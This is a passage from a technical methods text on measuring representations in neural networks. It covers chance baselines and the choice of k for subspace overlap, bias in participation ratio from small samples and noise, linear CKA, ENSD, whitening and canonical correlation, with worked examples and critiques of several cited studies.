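Searching for the best match also raises the baseline, because the best of many matches will be good by chance. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that help to add the two numbers. For each neuron, they searched a set of planes for the best match to its output direction. Each plane represents the sum as a position on a circle, with a period between 2 and 150. For the baseline, they ran the same search for every neuron in the layer and averaged the best matches. This average includes the increase caused by searching, which a formula for one random direction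 and one plane would leave out.

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, used random subspaces as the baseline, but in a model's output space rather than its activations. Lok enlarged a transformer from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 blocks, each with a gate, a number that scales the block's contribution. Slightly opening a gate moves the model's outputs in some direction, so the 36 gates define a 36-dimensional subspace. Lok measured this subspace after training on books and again after further training on code, and found a median angle of about 86° between the two. The output space had 12.9 million dimensions, one for each vocabulary entry at each of 256 token positions. When Lok drew random 36-dimensional subspaces from it, all the angles were between 85° and 90°. Lok concludes that training on code reoriented the subspace until it was nearly orthogonal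 to the old one, with about five of the 36 directions still shared.

The subspaces were close to perpendicular, but less so than random subspaces would be. In a space this large, the smallest of the 36 random angles should be about 89.8°, and the cosine of 86° is around twenty times the cosine of 89.8°. Lok reports the angles in ranges, and taking their midpoints gives an overlap of roughly 0.02, while chance is 36 divided by 12.9 million, or about 0.000003. The 5° range used for the baseline is too wide to show this difference.

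Uniformly random subspaces may not be the right comparison anyway. In a separate test, Lok changed the model's original parameters in 64 random directions and computed how its outputs would move. The resulting subspace came within 79.6° of the added one, although a random subspace of the same size would come no closer than about 89.8°. Apparently the outputs of a single network tend to move in similar directions even when the changes to its parameters are unrelated. Against this more realistic baseline, the five or so angles below 80° still stand out, so the small shared core is probably real. (The evidence for it is limited, since the "books" subspace came from a single checkpoint that stood in for the ones actually trained further on code.)

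### How many directions to keep

The overlap can depend entirely on k, the number of directions kept. For the four points in the first section, swapping the two variances gave an overlap of 0 when only one direction was kept and 1 when both were kept.

Researchers often set k by a variance threshold, such as the 95% used by Shai and colleagues. k can then differ between checkpoints, which changes the chance level. If k rises from 16 to 64 at a width of 4,096, the chance level rises from 0.004 to 0.016 even if nothing else changes. Cho and colleagues avoided this by using the same k for all of a network's training states.

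Feucht and colleagues chose the subspace dimension k by experiment. They trained a subspace so that copying the activations within it from one prompt to another would change the model's answer in a predicted way, then kept the k that worked best. They tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. Unlike a variance threshold, this method connects k to the model's behaviour. But the largest k they tried usually worked best, so 8 and 16 partly reflect where the search stopped. The safest approach is to plot the overlap over a range of k, with the chance level on the same axes.

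The two subspaces can have different dimensions. Dividing by the smaller dimension makes the overlap 1 whenever one subspace contains the other. Suppose a base model uses 10 directions, and a fine-tuned version uses the same 10 plus 10 new ones. The overlap is 1, even though half of the fine-tuned model's directions are new. Dividing tr(P_A P_B) by each dimension separately is more informative, because it gives 1 for the base model's subspace and 0.5 for the fine-tuned model's.

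Larger subspaces also overlap more by chance. For unequal sizes, the same symmetry argument gives a chance level equal to the larger dimension divided by d. Adding directions to a subspace cannot increase its smallest angle to another subspace, and usually reduces it. When Lok increased the number of random parameter directions from 64 to 1,024, the smallest angle to the 36 added directions fell from 79.6° to 59.2°. With shorter inputs, which make the output space smaller, it fell from 64.1° to 42.5°.

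### When two variances are nearly equal

If two directions have almost the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate the principal components by a large angle. Suppose the three largest variances are 1.01, 1.00 and 0.10, along perpendicular axes. A covariance of 0.01 between the first two axes, which a slightly different sample of text might produce, rotates the leading component by about 32°. Comparing only the leading components before and after would give a squared cosine of 0.72, which could be mistaken for a real change in the representation.

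However, the rotation stays within the plane of the first two axes, so the plane doesn't move and the overlap at k = 2 is still exactly 1. The same covariance of 0.01 between the second and third axes would tilt the plane by only 0.6°, because those variances are so far apart. When the covariance is much smaller than the gap between the variances, the angle in radians is roughly the covariance divided by the gap. The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this precise for subspaces of any size, using the gap between the variances inside the subspace and those outside it rather than the gaps within it.

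Choosing k where the spectrum drops sharply makes the overlap more stable across samples. If k = 16 and the sixteenth and seventeenth variances are nearly equal, the top 16 directions may include one of the two in one sample and the other in the next. That alone can lower the overlap by up to 1/16. For the same reason, a model's "third component" can be treated as a stable object only if its variance is well separated from those of its neighbours.

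### Weighting directions by variance

With k = 16, subspace overlap gives the sixteenth direction as much weight as the first and ignores the seventeenth. Linear CKA and the effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) instead use every direction and weight it by its variance.

Principal angles between activation subspaces compare directions across neurons, so the two activation matrices must have the same neurons as columns. Linear CKA and ENSD compare patterns across inputs, meaning the inputs' positions along each principal component, so they need the same inputs in the same order. The two networks can have different neurons or even different widths.

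Let X and Y be the two centred activation matrices, and let K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ. Each K is a table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is

CKA = tr(K_X K_Y) / √(tr(K_X²) tr(K_Y²))

Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Its numerator adds up the squared cosines between every pattern in X and every pattern in Y, each multiplied by the two patterns' variances (up to a constant that cancels). Harvey and colleagues interpret linear CKA in terms of decoding. If we fit linear readouts, with a penalty on large weights, to predict random targets separately from X and from Y, linear CKA is the average agreement between the two sets of predictions, scaled so that identical representations score 1.

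ENSD comes from Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, who wanted a version of PR for two datasets. They define it as the product of the two PRs and tr(K_X K_Y), after first dividing each K by its trace. Written out in full, this is

ENSD = tr(K_X) tr(K_Y) tr(K_X K_Y) / (tr(K_X²) tr(K_Y²))

The PR of X is tr(K_X)²/tr(K_X²), because XXᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, the matrix behind the covariance. The geometric mean of the two PRs is therefore tr(K_X) tr(K_Y) / √(tr(K_X²) tr(K_Y²)). Multiplying this by linear CKA gives the formula for ENSD exactly, so

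ENSD = CKA × √(PR_X × PR_Y)

Linear CKA is at most 1, so ENSD can't exceed the geometric mean of the PRs. Giaffar and colleagues therefore describe linear CKA as the fraction of the possible shared dimensionality that the representations actually share.

Suppose a representation starts with ten dimensions of equal variance and then changes in one of the ways in the table. The overlap column gives the mean squared cosine, computed on the patterns across inputs.

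| After the change | PR | Overlap | Linear CKA | ENSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten dimensions | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Four of the ten | 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Two of the ten and two new ones | 4 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Four new ones | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, tr(K_X) and tr(K_X²) are both 10 in suitable units, and the other three traces are all 4, so ENSD is 10 × 4 × 4 / (10 × 4) = 4. In the last row, tr(K_X K_Y) is 0, so ENSD is 0. PR falls from 10 to 4 in both rows, so it cannot distinguish a network that has discarded six dimensions from one that has replaced all of them.

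When variances are unequal, ENSD drops below the number of shared directions, sometimes far below. Giaffar and colleagues generated pairs of datasets that shared five directions out of ten. With equal variances, ENSD was 5. With decaying variances, it was 3.1 if the shared directions had the highest variance, but only 0.1 if they had the lowest. Canonical correlation analysis, which removes differences in variance before comparing the datasets, gave five shared directions in every case.

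ENSD can also exceed the smaller of the two PRs, which is odd for a count of shared dimensions. Suppose two representations use the same two patterns, with variances of 3 and 1 in the first representation and 3 and 2 in the second. Their PRs are 1.60 and 1.92, and ENSD is 1.69. The second pattern is weak in the first representation but gains weight from its higher variance in the second representation. It's therefore better to treat ENSD as a weighted summary than as the size of a subspace.

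ENSD and principal angles can give opposite answers for the same pair of models because of the difference between neurons and inputs. If fine-tuning moved ten patterns onto ten new directions at right angles to the old ones, the overlap of the activation subspaces would fall to 0 while ENSD stayed at 10. Conversely, if the two inputs on the long arm of the four-point cross from the first section traded places with the two on the short arm, the cloud would be identical, so the covariance matrix, PR and principal angles wouldn't change. But ENSD between the old and new matrices would be 0.69, less than half of the PR of 1.47, because each input would have a different activation. A researcher can compute both measures for a base model and its fine-tuned version to see which of these changes has happened.

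ENSD also has a chance level, which depends on the number of inputs. After centring, patterns across n inputs lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Two unrelated representations with ten equal dimensions each have an expected ENSD of 10 × 10/(n − 1), so they would appear to share two dimensions with 51 inputs and 0.1 with 1,001.

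## How many inputs are needed

PR comes out too low when it is computed from too few inputs, and the error is greatest for representations with the most dimensions. A small sample can therefore hide much of a real change between two checkpoints.

### Why a small sample lowers PR

The cause is easiest to see when all rows of the centred activation matrix X have the same length. The formula for PR, tr(K)²/tr(K²) with K = XXᵀ, uses only dot products between rows. In this case, PR is one divided by the average squared cosine between rows, over all P × P pairs of the P inputs.

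Two different inputs have an expected squared cosine of 1/PR_true, where PR_true is the value for an unlimited supply of inputs. But P of the pairs match an input with itself, and their squared cosine is always 1. These self-pairs make up a share 1/P of the total, so

1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/PR_true

where PR_naive is the result of putting the sample straight into the formula.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general law for brain recordings, in which the Q recorded neurons are also a sample:

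1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

The law assumes centred data, rows of roughly equal length, columns of roughly equal length, and large values of P, Q and PR_true. With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true PR of 50, it gives a measured PR of about 29.

When a researcher has recorded every neuron in a layer of a language model, there is no larger population to estimate, so the 1/Q term drops out. Even if it applied, it would only lower a PR of 200 to 191 at a width of 4,096. The 1/P term remains, and the table shows its effect on two models whose true PRs are 200 and 100.

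| Inputs | Reading for 200 | Reading for 100 | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 33 | 17% |
| 100 | 67 | 50 | 25% |
| 500 | 143 | 83 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 91 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 99 | 50% |

With 100 inputs, measured PR falls by a quarter when the true PR halves. For measured PR to be within 10% of the true PR, the number of inputs must be about nine times the true PR.

When rows have unequal lengths, the effective number of inputs is smaller than P. Chun and colleagues show that P should then be replaced by this effective number, which is the participation ratio of the rows' squared lengths. For example, if 10 of 1,000 tokens have squared lengths 100 times those of the rest, the effective number of inputs is only about 39.

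### Five gradients, at most five dimensions

PR_naive cannot exceed P, and this can limit a result, as in a speech recognition study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*. They fine-tuned three speech models on five Chinese dialects at three learning rates. At each training step they computed one gradient per dialect and applied the PR formula to the five gradients without centring, so the result had to lie between 1 and 5. It rose quickly and stayed close to 5 in successful runs, while in failed runs it either stayed low for long periods or kept fluctuating.

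This distinguishes good runs from bad ones, but a value near 5 does not estimate how many directions the gradients use. Under the sampling law, a true PR of 50 would give a measured value of about 4.5, and a true PR of 500 would give about 4.95.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the spectrum is more informative than the cosines between gradients, since vectors in a very high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. But the same objection applies to PR. For five gradients of equal length, PR is exactly 5/(1 + 4c), where c is the average squared cosine between different gradients, so a value near 5 just means that the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Unlike the cosines, the spectrum also depends on the gradients' lengths, so a low PR can also mean that one dialect's gradient was much longer than the others.

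### Averaging over distinct inputs

Self-pairs cause the bias, so Chun and colleagues leave them out. They estimate the numerator and denominator of PR separately, averaging only over distinct inputs (and over distinct neurons, if those are sampled too). Centring complicates this, because subtracting the sample mean makes every row depend on every other row. Their formula therefore needs four distinct inputs at a time. For a fully observed layer, it is equivalent to

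PR_corrected = mean of |a − b|² |c − d|² / mean of ((a − b)·(c − d))²

where each mean runs over all choices of four different rows a, b, c and d. Subtracting b from a cancels the population mean, so there is no need to estimate it. Each difference has covariance 2C, and the two differences have no input in common, so the expected numerator is 4 tr(C)² and the expected denominator is 4 tr(C²). Their ratio is the true PR.

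The four-point cross from the first section is the smallest possible example. The three ways to split its points into two pairs contribute 256, 100 and 100 to the numerator and 0, 100 and 100 to the denominator. The corrected estimate is therefore 456/200 = 2.28, compared with the naive value of 1.47. This is too high, because points in a plane cannot have a PR above 2. Estimates from very few inputs will often be this unstable.

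The correction also magnifies chance variation, because the naive PR compresses differences in the true PR and the correction expands them again. With 100 equal-length inputs, a naive PR of 67 corresponds to a true PR of 203, and a naive PR of 68 corresponds to 212.

A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is biased. For 1,000 inputs of equal length and a true PR of 100, the correction removes an error of about 9. By the leading-order formula in Chun and colleagues' appendix, the remaining bias is 0.4 times a factor that depends on how the data are distributed and is zero for some symmetric distributions. Researchers with several subsamples can reduce this bias by averaging the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, since the division causes it.

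#### Tests on synthetic data, brains and Llama 3

Chun and colleagues first generated data with a true dimension of 50. They varied the number of inputs with the number of neurons fixed at 100, then varied the number of neurons with the number of inputs fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50, except for a slight bias in very small samples. They also added noise, but its variance was 0.2 against a signal variance of 50, so the experiment mainly tests the sampling correction.

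Chun and colleagues next used four sets of brain responses to natural images: calcium imaging from the visual cortex of mice, two sets of electrode recordings from macaques, and human fMRI. The true PR of these datasets is unknown, so they checked whether the estimate changed across subsamples of different sizes. The fully corrected estimate changed least. The estimate corrected only for inputs stayed steady as the number of images varied but still depended on the number of neurons. A good estimator must be steady, but steadiness doesn't prove the estimate is correct, since recording noise could raise it at every sample size.

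The language-model test used Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages from FLORES+, a translation dataset. It used the 4,096-dimensional representation of each sentence's last token. As expected when every neuron in the layer is observed, correcting for neurons alone was no better than the naive estimate, while correcting for inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both.

With only a tenth of the sentences, or about 48, the naive estimate was far too low across the layers. It still preserved the overall profile, in which PR rises towards the middle layers and then falls. The corrected estimate also revealed finer differences between layers. The sampling law predicts this pattern: for a fixed number of inputs, a higher true PR always gives a higher reading, but the high values are squeezed together. True values of 100 and 200 would read as 32 and 39 with 48 inputs. (The order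 is only safe if row lengths are about equally uneven in every layer.)

For a fully observed layer, the version that corrects only for inputs is the safer choice. The version that also corrects for neurons leaves out each neuron's product with itself, which can cause a large error if one coordinate dominates. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has half the variance, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 directions that mix the other coordinates. The true PR is about 4, but correcting for neurons would give about 307, even with unlimited inputs.

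No correction is needed if the inputs are the whole population of interest. For example, if a researcher wants the PR of activations on a particular benchmark and has run every question in it, the naive value is exact. Chun and colleagues also give formulas for samples from a population of known, finite size.

### Noise pushes PR up

Noise raises PR, whereas a small sample lowers it. Suppose a representation has ten directions of variance 1 in a layer of width 1,000, and noise independently adds a variance of 0.01 to each coordinate. Although the noise in each coordinate is small, its total variance is 10, equal to the signal's, and PR rises from 10 to about 39.

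Noise can affect network activations as well as brain recordings. A fixed network gives the same activations for the same text, apart from rounding, but if each row is a token's average activation over a few randomly chosen contexts, the choice of contexts introduces an error in every coordinate.

Gradients computed from random batches have errors of the same kind, which may have contributed to Wang and colleagues' values near 5. As training converges, the part of the gradient common to all dialects shrinks, but the differences between random batches may not shrink. With a billion or more dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular, which raises PR towards its maximum. Computing two gradients per dialect from separate batches would test whether these errors contributed to the high values.

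*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) warns that noise raises PR while limited sampling lowers it. The two errors can cancel. For example, with about 14 inputs, the noisy representation above would give a PR of roughly 10, which happens to be correct.

Oskin's remedy is a split-half cross-covariance. The researcher measures every row twice with independent noise, for instance by averaging over two separate sets of contexts, centres the two resulting matrices X₁ and X₂, and uses the cross-covariance X₁ᵀX₂/P in place of the ordinary covariance. The ordinary covariance multiplies each coordinate's noise by itself, which always gives a positive result, while the cross-covariance multiplies it by independent noise, and these products average to zero. The expected cross-covariance is therefore the covariance of the signal alone, and its PR in the example is 10.

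With few rows, the noise products don't cancel completely. Singular values can't be negative, so the leftover noise adds many small positive ones. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) applies the PR formula to the singular values of a cross-covariance to count the dimensions that two views of the same data share. It used 10,000 samples, and the count was stable as long as the learned embeddings were at least as wide as the true number of dimensions.

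Chun and colleagues combine two repeated measurements with their averages over distinct indices, so they don't need singular values. This doesn't remove noise that is correlated between the two measurements, such as a slow drift in a recording. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) also splits repeated trials to get an unbiased estimate of the distance between two representations.

Oskin's models show why a reliable PR is useful. He trained the same 12-layer model from eight random seeds. Five converged, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 19.0 to 19.7 and PRs of 98 to 107 in the early layers. The other three failed to converge, with perplexities of 21.6 to 39.5 and PRs of 30 to 46. Oskin also measured legibility by using each unit's weights to predict the eight tokens that drive it most strongly. The failed models still scored higher (41 to 49%) than the converged models (34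 to 38%).

The likely reason is that when one direction dominates, many units respond to the same tokens, so their responses are easy to predict but hardly distinguish the units. Oskin therefore always reports PR next to the legibility score. If all eight seeds had the same number of inputs, having too few couldn't have created the gap in PR, because a small sample shrinks differences in PR.

### Overlap between two samples of the same population

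Estimation error usually lowers the overlap of two subspaces that are really the same. Suppose two samples of text come from the same source and go through the same model. The true subspaces are identical, but the leading components of each sample tilt away from them in different directions, so the measured overlap is below 1. (The error can occasionally raise it, for instance if the same unusual document is in both samples and pulls both subspaces towards it.)

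The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the size of the tilt. Let C be the true covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on in decreasing order, and let Ĉ be the covariance of the sample. The angles θ₁ to θ_k are the principal angles between the true and estimated subspaces of the top k directions. One common form of the theorem is

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k) ≤ 2√k ‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1})

where ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest error in the variance along any single direction. In words, the tilt is at most proportional to the error in the covariance, divided by the gap between the last variance kept and the first one dropped. Squaring both sides and dividing by k turns this into a bound on the overlap between the true and estimated subspaces:

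overlap ≥ 1 − 4‖Ĉ − C‖² / (λ_k − λ_{k+1})²

The theorem guarantees an overlap of at least 0.96 if the error is a tenth of the gap, but it gives no guarantee if the error is half the gap or more. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of independent inputs, so four times as many inputs roughly halve the error and reduce the possible loss of overlap to about a quarter.

The bound covers the worst case, and the typical loss is smaller. For normally distributed data with variance 1 in ten directions and 0.05 in the other 990, random-matrix theory gives an expected overlap of about 0.90 between two independent samples of 1,000 inputs each. The expected overlap falls to 0.81 with 500 inputs per sample and 0.61 with 200. The chance level is 0.01, so 0.61 would look like strong but partial agreement, even though the true subspaces are identical.

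Using the same inputs for both models avoids much of this problem. If fine-tuning has changed nothing, running the base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompts gives an overlap of exactly 1. Sampling error still affects how well the result carries over to other prompts.

### The split-half ceiling

When the inputs differ between conditions, the measured overlap should be compared with a ceiling as well as a chance level. One can estimate the ceiling by randomly splitting the inputs for one condition into two halves, extracting a subspace from each half and computing their overlap. The average over many random splits is roughly the highest overlap to expect between two conditions with identical subspaces. Because each half has only half the inputs, the overlap between conditions should also be computed from half-sized samples.

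If the two conditions have different ceilings, a rough correction is to divide the measured overlap by the geometric mean of the ceilings. This correction assumes that the estimation errors are spread over many directions unrelated to either subspace, so the uncorrected values should appear beside the corrected ones.

Oskin ran this kind of check on the lists of eight tokens that drive each unit most strongly. Lists recomputed from new contexts agreed with the originals 64% of the time with eight contexts per half, and 86% of the time with 96. If two different methods agreed 60% of the time, that would therefore be close to the best possible result with eight contexts per half, but with 96 it would indicate a real difference between the methods.

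A ceiling can change how an overlap should be interpreted. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) extracted two-dimensional subspaces for five categories of request that a model might refuse, such as requests for harmful or copyrighted material. They tested the subspaces' stability by resampling the training examples with replacement and extracting the subspaces again.

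| Model | Same category, resampled | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces "highly reproducible" because the resampled overlaps are about 700 to 1,460 times the chance level. That rules out random subspaces, but it is a very weak test of reproducibility because the chance level is only about 0.0005. An overlap of 0.331 between versions of the same subspace means that much of the subspace changed when the examples did.

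For Llama and Mistral, different categories overlap about as much as one category does with itself when resampled, so the categories in either model could all have the same subspace. The much lower overlap between categories in Mistral may therefore come from less precise estimates rather than more separate representations. Only Gemma's results suggest a difference between categories. The comparison is rough because the resampling results come from the eighth layer from the end, while the overlaps between categories are averages over the last twelve layers. The paper also does not specify whether it compared the resampled subspaces with each other or with the original.

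A small gap between variances could explain the instability. Sharma and colleagues keep two directions instead of one partly because the leading eigenvalues are not well separated. But if the second and third variances are also close, the Davis–Kahan bound is weak for the two-dimensional subspace too.

### Resampling documents and matching sample sizes

The sampling law and the correction both assume independent inputs, but tokens from the same document are not independent. With 100 documents of 500 tokens each and a true PR of 200, the measured PR would be 199 if all 50,000 tokens were independent. If two tokens from the same document have an average squared cosine of 0.1, it drops to about 168. Leaving out self-pairs barely helps, because the bias comes from pairs of different tokens in the same document. Averaging only over pairs of tokens from different documents fixes this.

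A bootstrap estimates error bars for a result by drawing new samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the result each time. It should draw whole documents, with all their tokens. Drawing tokens separately treats all 50,000 as independent observations, which makes the error bars too narrow. If the prompts were written from a few templates, the bootstrap should draw whole templates, with all their prompts.

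Another problem with bootstrapping PR is that drawing with replacement puts copies of the same input in the sample. These copies act like extra self-pairs, and together they add a second 1/P to the law. With 100 independent inputs and a true PR of 200, the original sample gives a PR of 67, but the bootstrap samples average about 40, so an interval taken directly from them could exclude even the original value. To avoid this, one can treat copies as the same input when computing the corrected PR, or draw smaller samples without replacement and allow for their size when estimating the uncertainty.

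Any comparison should use the same number of inputs on both sides. A model with a true PR of 200 has a measured PR of about 67 on 100 inputs and 143 on 500, so unequal samples could make two identical checkpoints look very different. If one category has 100 prompts and another has 500, the researcher can repeatedly draw 100 from the larger one and average the results. Equal sample sizes keep equal PRs from looking different, but real differences still look smaller than they are, so the corrected estimate is needed to judge their size. Models with different tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so comparisons between them should match the documents first and then the number of tokens taken from each document.

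## Dominant directions and whitening

One or two very strong directions can almost entirely determine PR, subspace overlap or linear CKA, even with unlimited inputs. Such directions are common in language models, whose activations are often anisotropic, meaning they are spread unequally across directions. Often the activations have a large common mean, or a few coordinates have very high variance.

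Suppose one direction in a layer has a variance of 900 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. PR is 1,000²/810,100, or 1.23, but without the strong direction it would be 100. If fine-tuning removed fifty of the weak directions, PR would fall only from 1.23 to 1.11.

A second model might have the same strong direction, with the same pattern across inputs, but a hundred weak directions unrelated to the first model's. The overlap of the leading components is then 1, and linear CKA is 810,000/810,100, or 0.9999, although the models share only one of their 101 directions.

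The strongest directions often lie close to single coordinates. If the top four directions in a base model and its fine-tuned version are the same four outlier coordinates, the overlap at k = 4 is 1, regardless of how the other directions changed. At k = 20 and a width of 4,096, the overlap would be about 0.20 if the other sixteen directions were unrelated. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has these outliers, so a high overlap at small k is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved the rest of the representation.

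Anisotropy scores based only on the spectrum can't identify which directions cause the anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that one such score, IsoScore*, is the same for any two covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues, even if their eigenvectors differ. At width d, its formula simplifies to (PR − 1)/(d − 1), with PR computed from a regularised covariance matrix, so it adds almost no information if PR is already reported.

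### Shared means and rogue coordinates

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, credit Ethayarajh with showing in 2019 that activations from BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, with average cosines approaching 1 in the upper layers. They measured an average cosine of 0.997 over 2,000 vectors from GPT-2's final layer.

The average cosine mostly measures the mean. Over all pairs, it equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so it is near 1 only when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. If the vectors had high variance along one direction, on both sides of zero, their cosines would be near 1 and −1 and would cancel. Centring removes a common mean, so a narrow cone need not affect centred PR or overlap.

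Centring does not remove high-variance coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few coordinates with high variance and means far from zero dominate cosine similarity. These are the "rogue dimensions" that distorted the component count for Pythia-160m.

Timkey and van Schijndel describe three remedies. The first is to subtract the mean and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. The second, from earlier work on word vectors, is to subtract the mean and remove the top d/100 principal components, where d is the vector's width (about 41 components for a width of 4,096). The third is to replace each entry of a vector with its rank, so that if the largest value is 500, it ranks only one place above the next largest. Ranking doesn't require corpus statistics, but the outliers still tend to occupy the top or bottom ranks.

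The effect of rescaling depends on the inputs as well as the model. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared LLaMA2's similarity scores for noun compounds before and after dividing by standard deviations. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96 for naturalistic English sentences and 0.65 for neutral ones.

It can also matter in one family of models and not another. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 78 words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk". They averaged each word's activations in each role, then split the averages into an effect of the word, an effect of the class (noun or verb) and an interaction specific to each combination of word and class. With two classes, the class effect is a single direction. The table gives the share of the word effects' squared length that lies along this direction in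 the deepest layer, before and after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

| Model | Chance (1/d) | Raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 0.0013 | 0.0053 | 0.0052 |
| BabyLM 350M | 0.0010 | 0.0061 | 0.0056 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.0005 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.0013 | 0.0081 | 0.0058 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.0010 | 0.0195 | 0.0067 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0005 | 0.0234 | 0.0055 |

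Rescaling cut the overlap more than fourfold in the largest Pythia model but hardly changed it in the BabyLM models. In the raw values, word and class appear to become more entangled as Pythia grows, but this trend disappears after rescaling. The two families differ in architecture and training data (about 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 3 billion for BabyLM), so this comparison can't explain why outliers matter more in Pythia.

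Houghton and colleagues conclude that word and class are nearly but not exactly orthogonal, because even the rescaled overlaps are 4 to 11 times the chance level. However, the chance level for unrelated vectors from an anisotropic cloud is about 1/PR, not 1/d. Unrelated vectors would give an overlap of 0.0055 at a PR of about 180, which is not implausible for a layer 2,048 wide. Dividing by standard deviations doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates, so the remaining anisotropy could explain the excess.

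### Whitening and whitened cosine

In the four-point cross from the first section, both neurons have a variance of 2.5. Dividing each by its standard deviation makes the cross smaller but doesn't change its shape, so the long arm still has four times the variance of the short one. Whitening instead subtracts the mean and multiplies by C^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix. This rescales the data along the principal components so that every direction has a variance of 1.

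Whitened cosine is the cosine between two directions after this rescaling:

cos_w(v, w) = vᵀC⁻¹w / √(vᵀC⁻¹v × wᵀC⁻¹w)

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a raw cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Whitening here divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. In standard deviations, all the entries have the same size, but the vectors match in sign on the first coordinate and differ on the second. The raw cosine is close to 1 because its larger scale gives the first coordinate most of the weight.

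Those units are partly arbitrary. If a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix M, the weights applied to them can be adjusted to compensate, just as they can for a rotation. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied such changes to representations of CIFAR-10 images, and the cosines and nearest neighbours changed. Whitened cosine would not have changed, because the vectors become Mv and Mw, the covariance becomes MCMᵀ, and the factors of M cancel.

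The whitened cosine between v and w is also the correlation between the linear readouts C⁻¹v and C⁻¹w over inputs with covariance C. If v is the difference between the means of two groups that both have covariance C, then C⁻¹v is the best linear readout for telling the groups apart. For directions that are already readouts, such as linear probe weights, the formula should use C instead of C⁻¹.

Theory gives some reason to expect trained networks to use such readouts. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) analyses an idealised attention head that should respond only when one token contains one feature and another token contains a second. It proves that training gives a weight matrix whose singular vectors are proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is a feature's direction and Σ is a matrix built from all the features in the same way as a covariance.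 The head therefore detects a feature along a direction different from the feature's own, unless the features are spread evenly. Real heads are more complicated, so this result supports looking at whitened directions but doesn't show that models use them.

The main drawback of whitening is that it amplifies weak directions whether they carry signal or noise. In an experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* reports variances from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and about 1 afterwards. Whitening therefore magnified the weakest direction 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weakest direction held only rounding or sampling error, that error would count as much as the strongest signal.

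Data whitened by its own covariance also has a PR equal to its rank by construction. For example, 600 inputs at a width of 4,096 would have a PR of 599 for any network with enough independent directions. Such data has no leading components to compare, because all its variances are equal. A researcher who wants a whitened overlap has to choose the subspaces before whitening, or whiten with the covariance of other data.

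### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) whitens both representations and compares their patterns across inputs. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one network's neurons and any weighted sum of the other's. Each later correlation is the highest among sums uncorrelated with those already found.

A neuron's centred activations form a vector with one entry per input, so each network's neurons span a subspace of that vector space. The canonical correlations between two networks are the cosines of the principal angles between their subspaces. Harvey and colleagues note that the mean squared canonical correlation equals the linear CKA of the whitened representations. For the two models that shared one strong pattern and had a hundred unrelated weak ones, this mean is 1/101, or about 0.01, whereas ordinary linear CKA was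 0.9999.

CCA cannot distinguish between networks when there are too few inputs. With n inputs, centred neuron activations lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If each network has at least n − 1 linearly independent neurons after centring, both sets of neurons span the whole space and every canonical correlation is 1. This happens even if one network outputs random numbers.

The problem begins well before that point. Subspaces of dimensions p and q inside n − 1 dimensions must share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of width 768, at least 537 of the 768 correlations must therefore be exactly 1, and the expected mean squared correlation between unrelated layers is 0.77. With 10,000 inputs, that expected value drops to 0.08.

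SVCCA, introduced in 2017, reduces p and q by first keeping only the leading principal components of each network, often as many as are needed to explain 99% of the variance. This makes the comparison sensitive to outliers again. If the strong direction in the first example had a variance of 9,900 instead of 900, it would explain 99% of the variance by itself, and SVCCA would compare only that direction.

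Projection weighting keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to canonical patterns that account for more of one network's activations. The weights come from only one network, so swapping the two can change the score.

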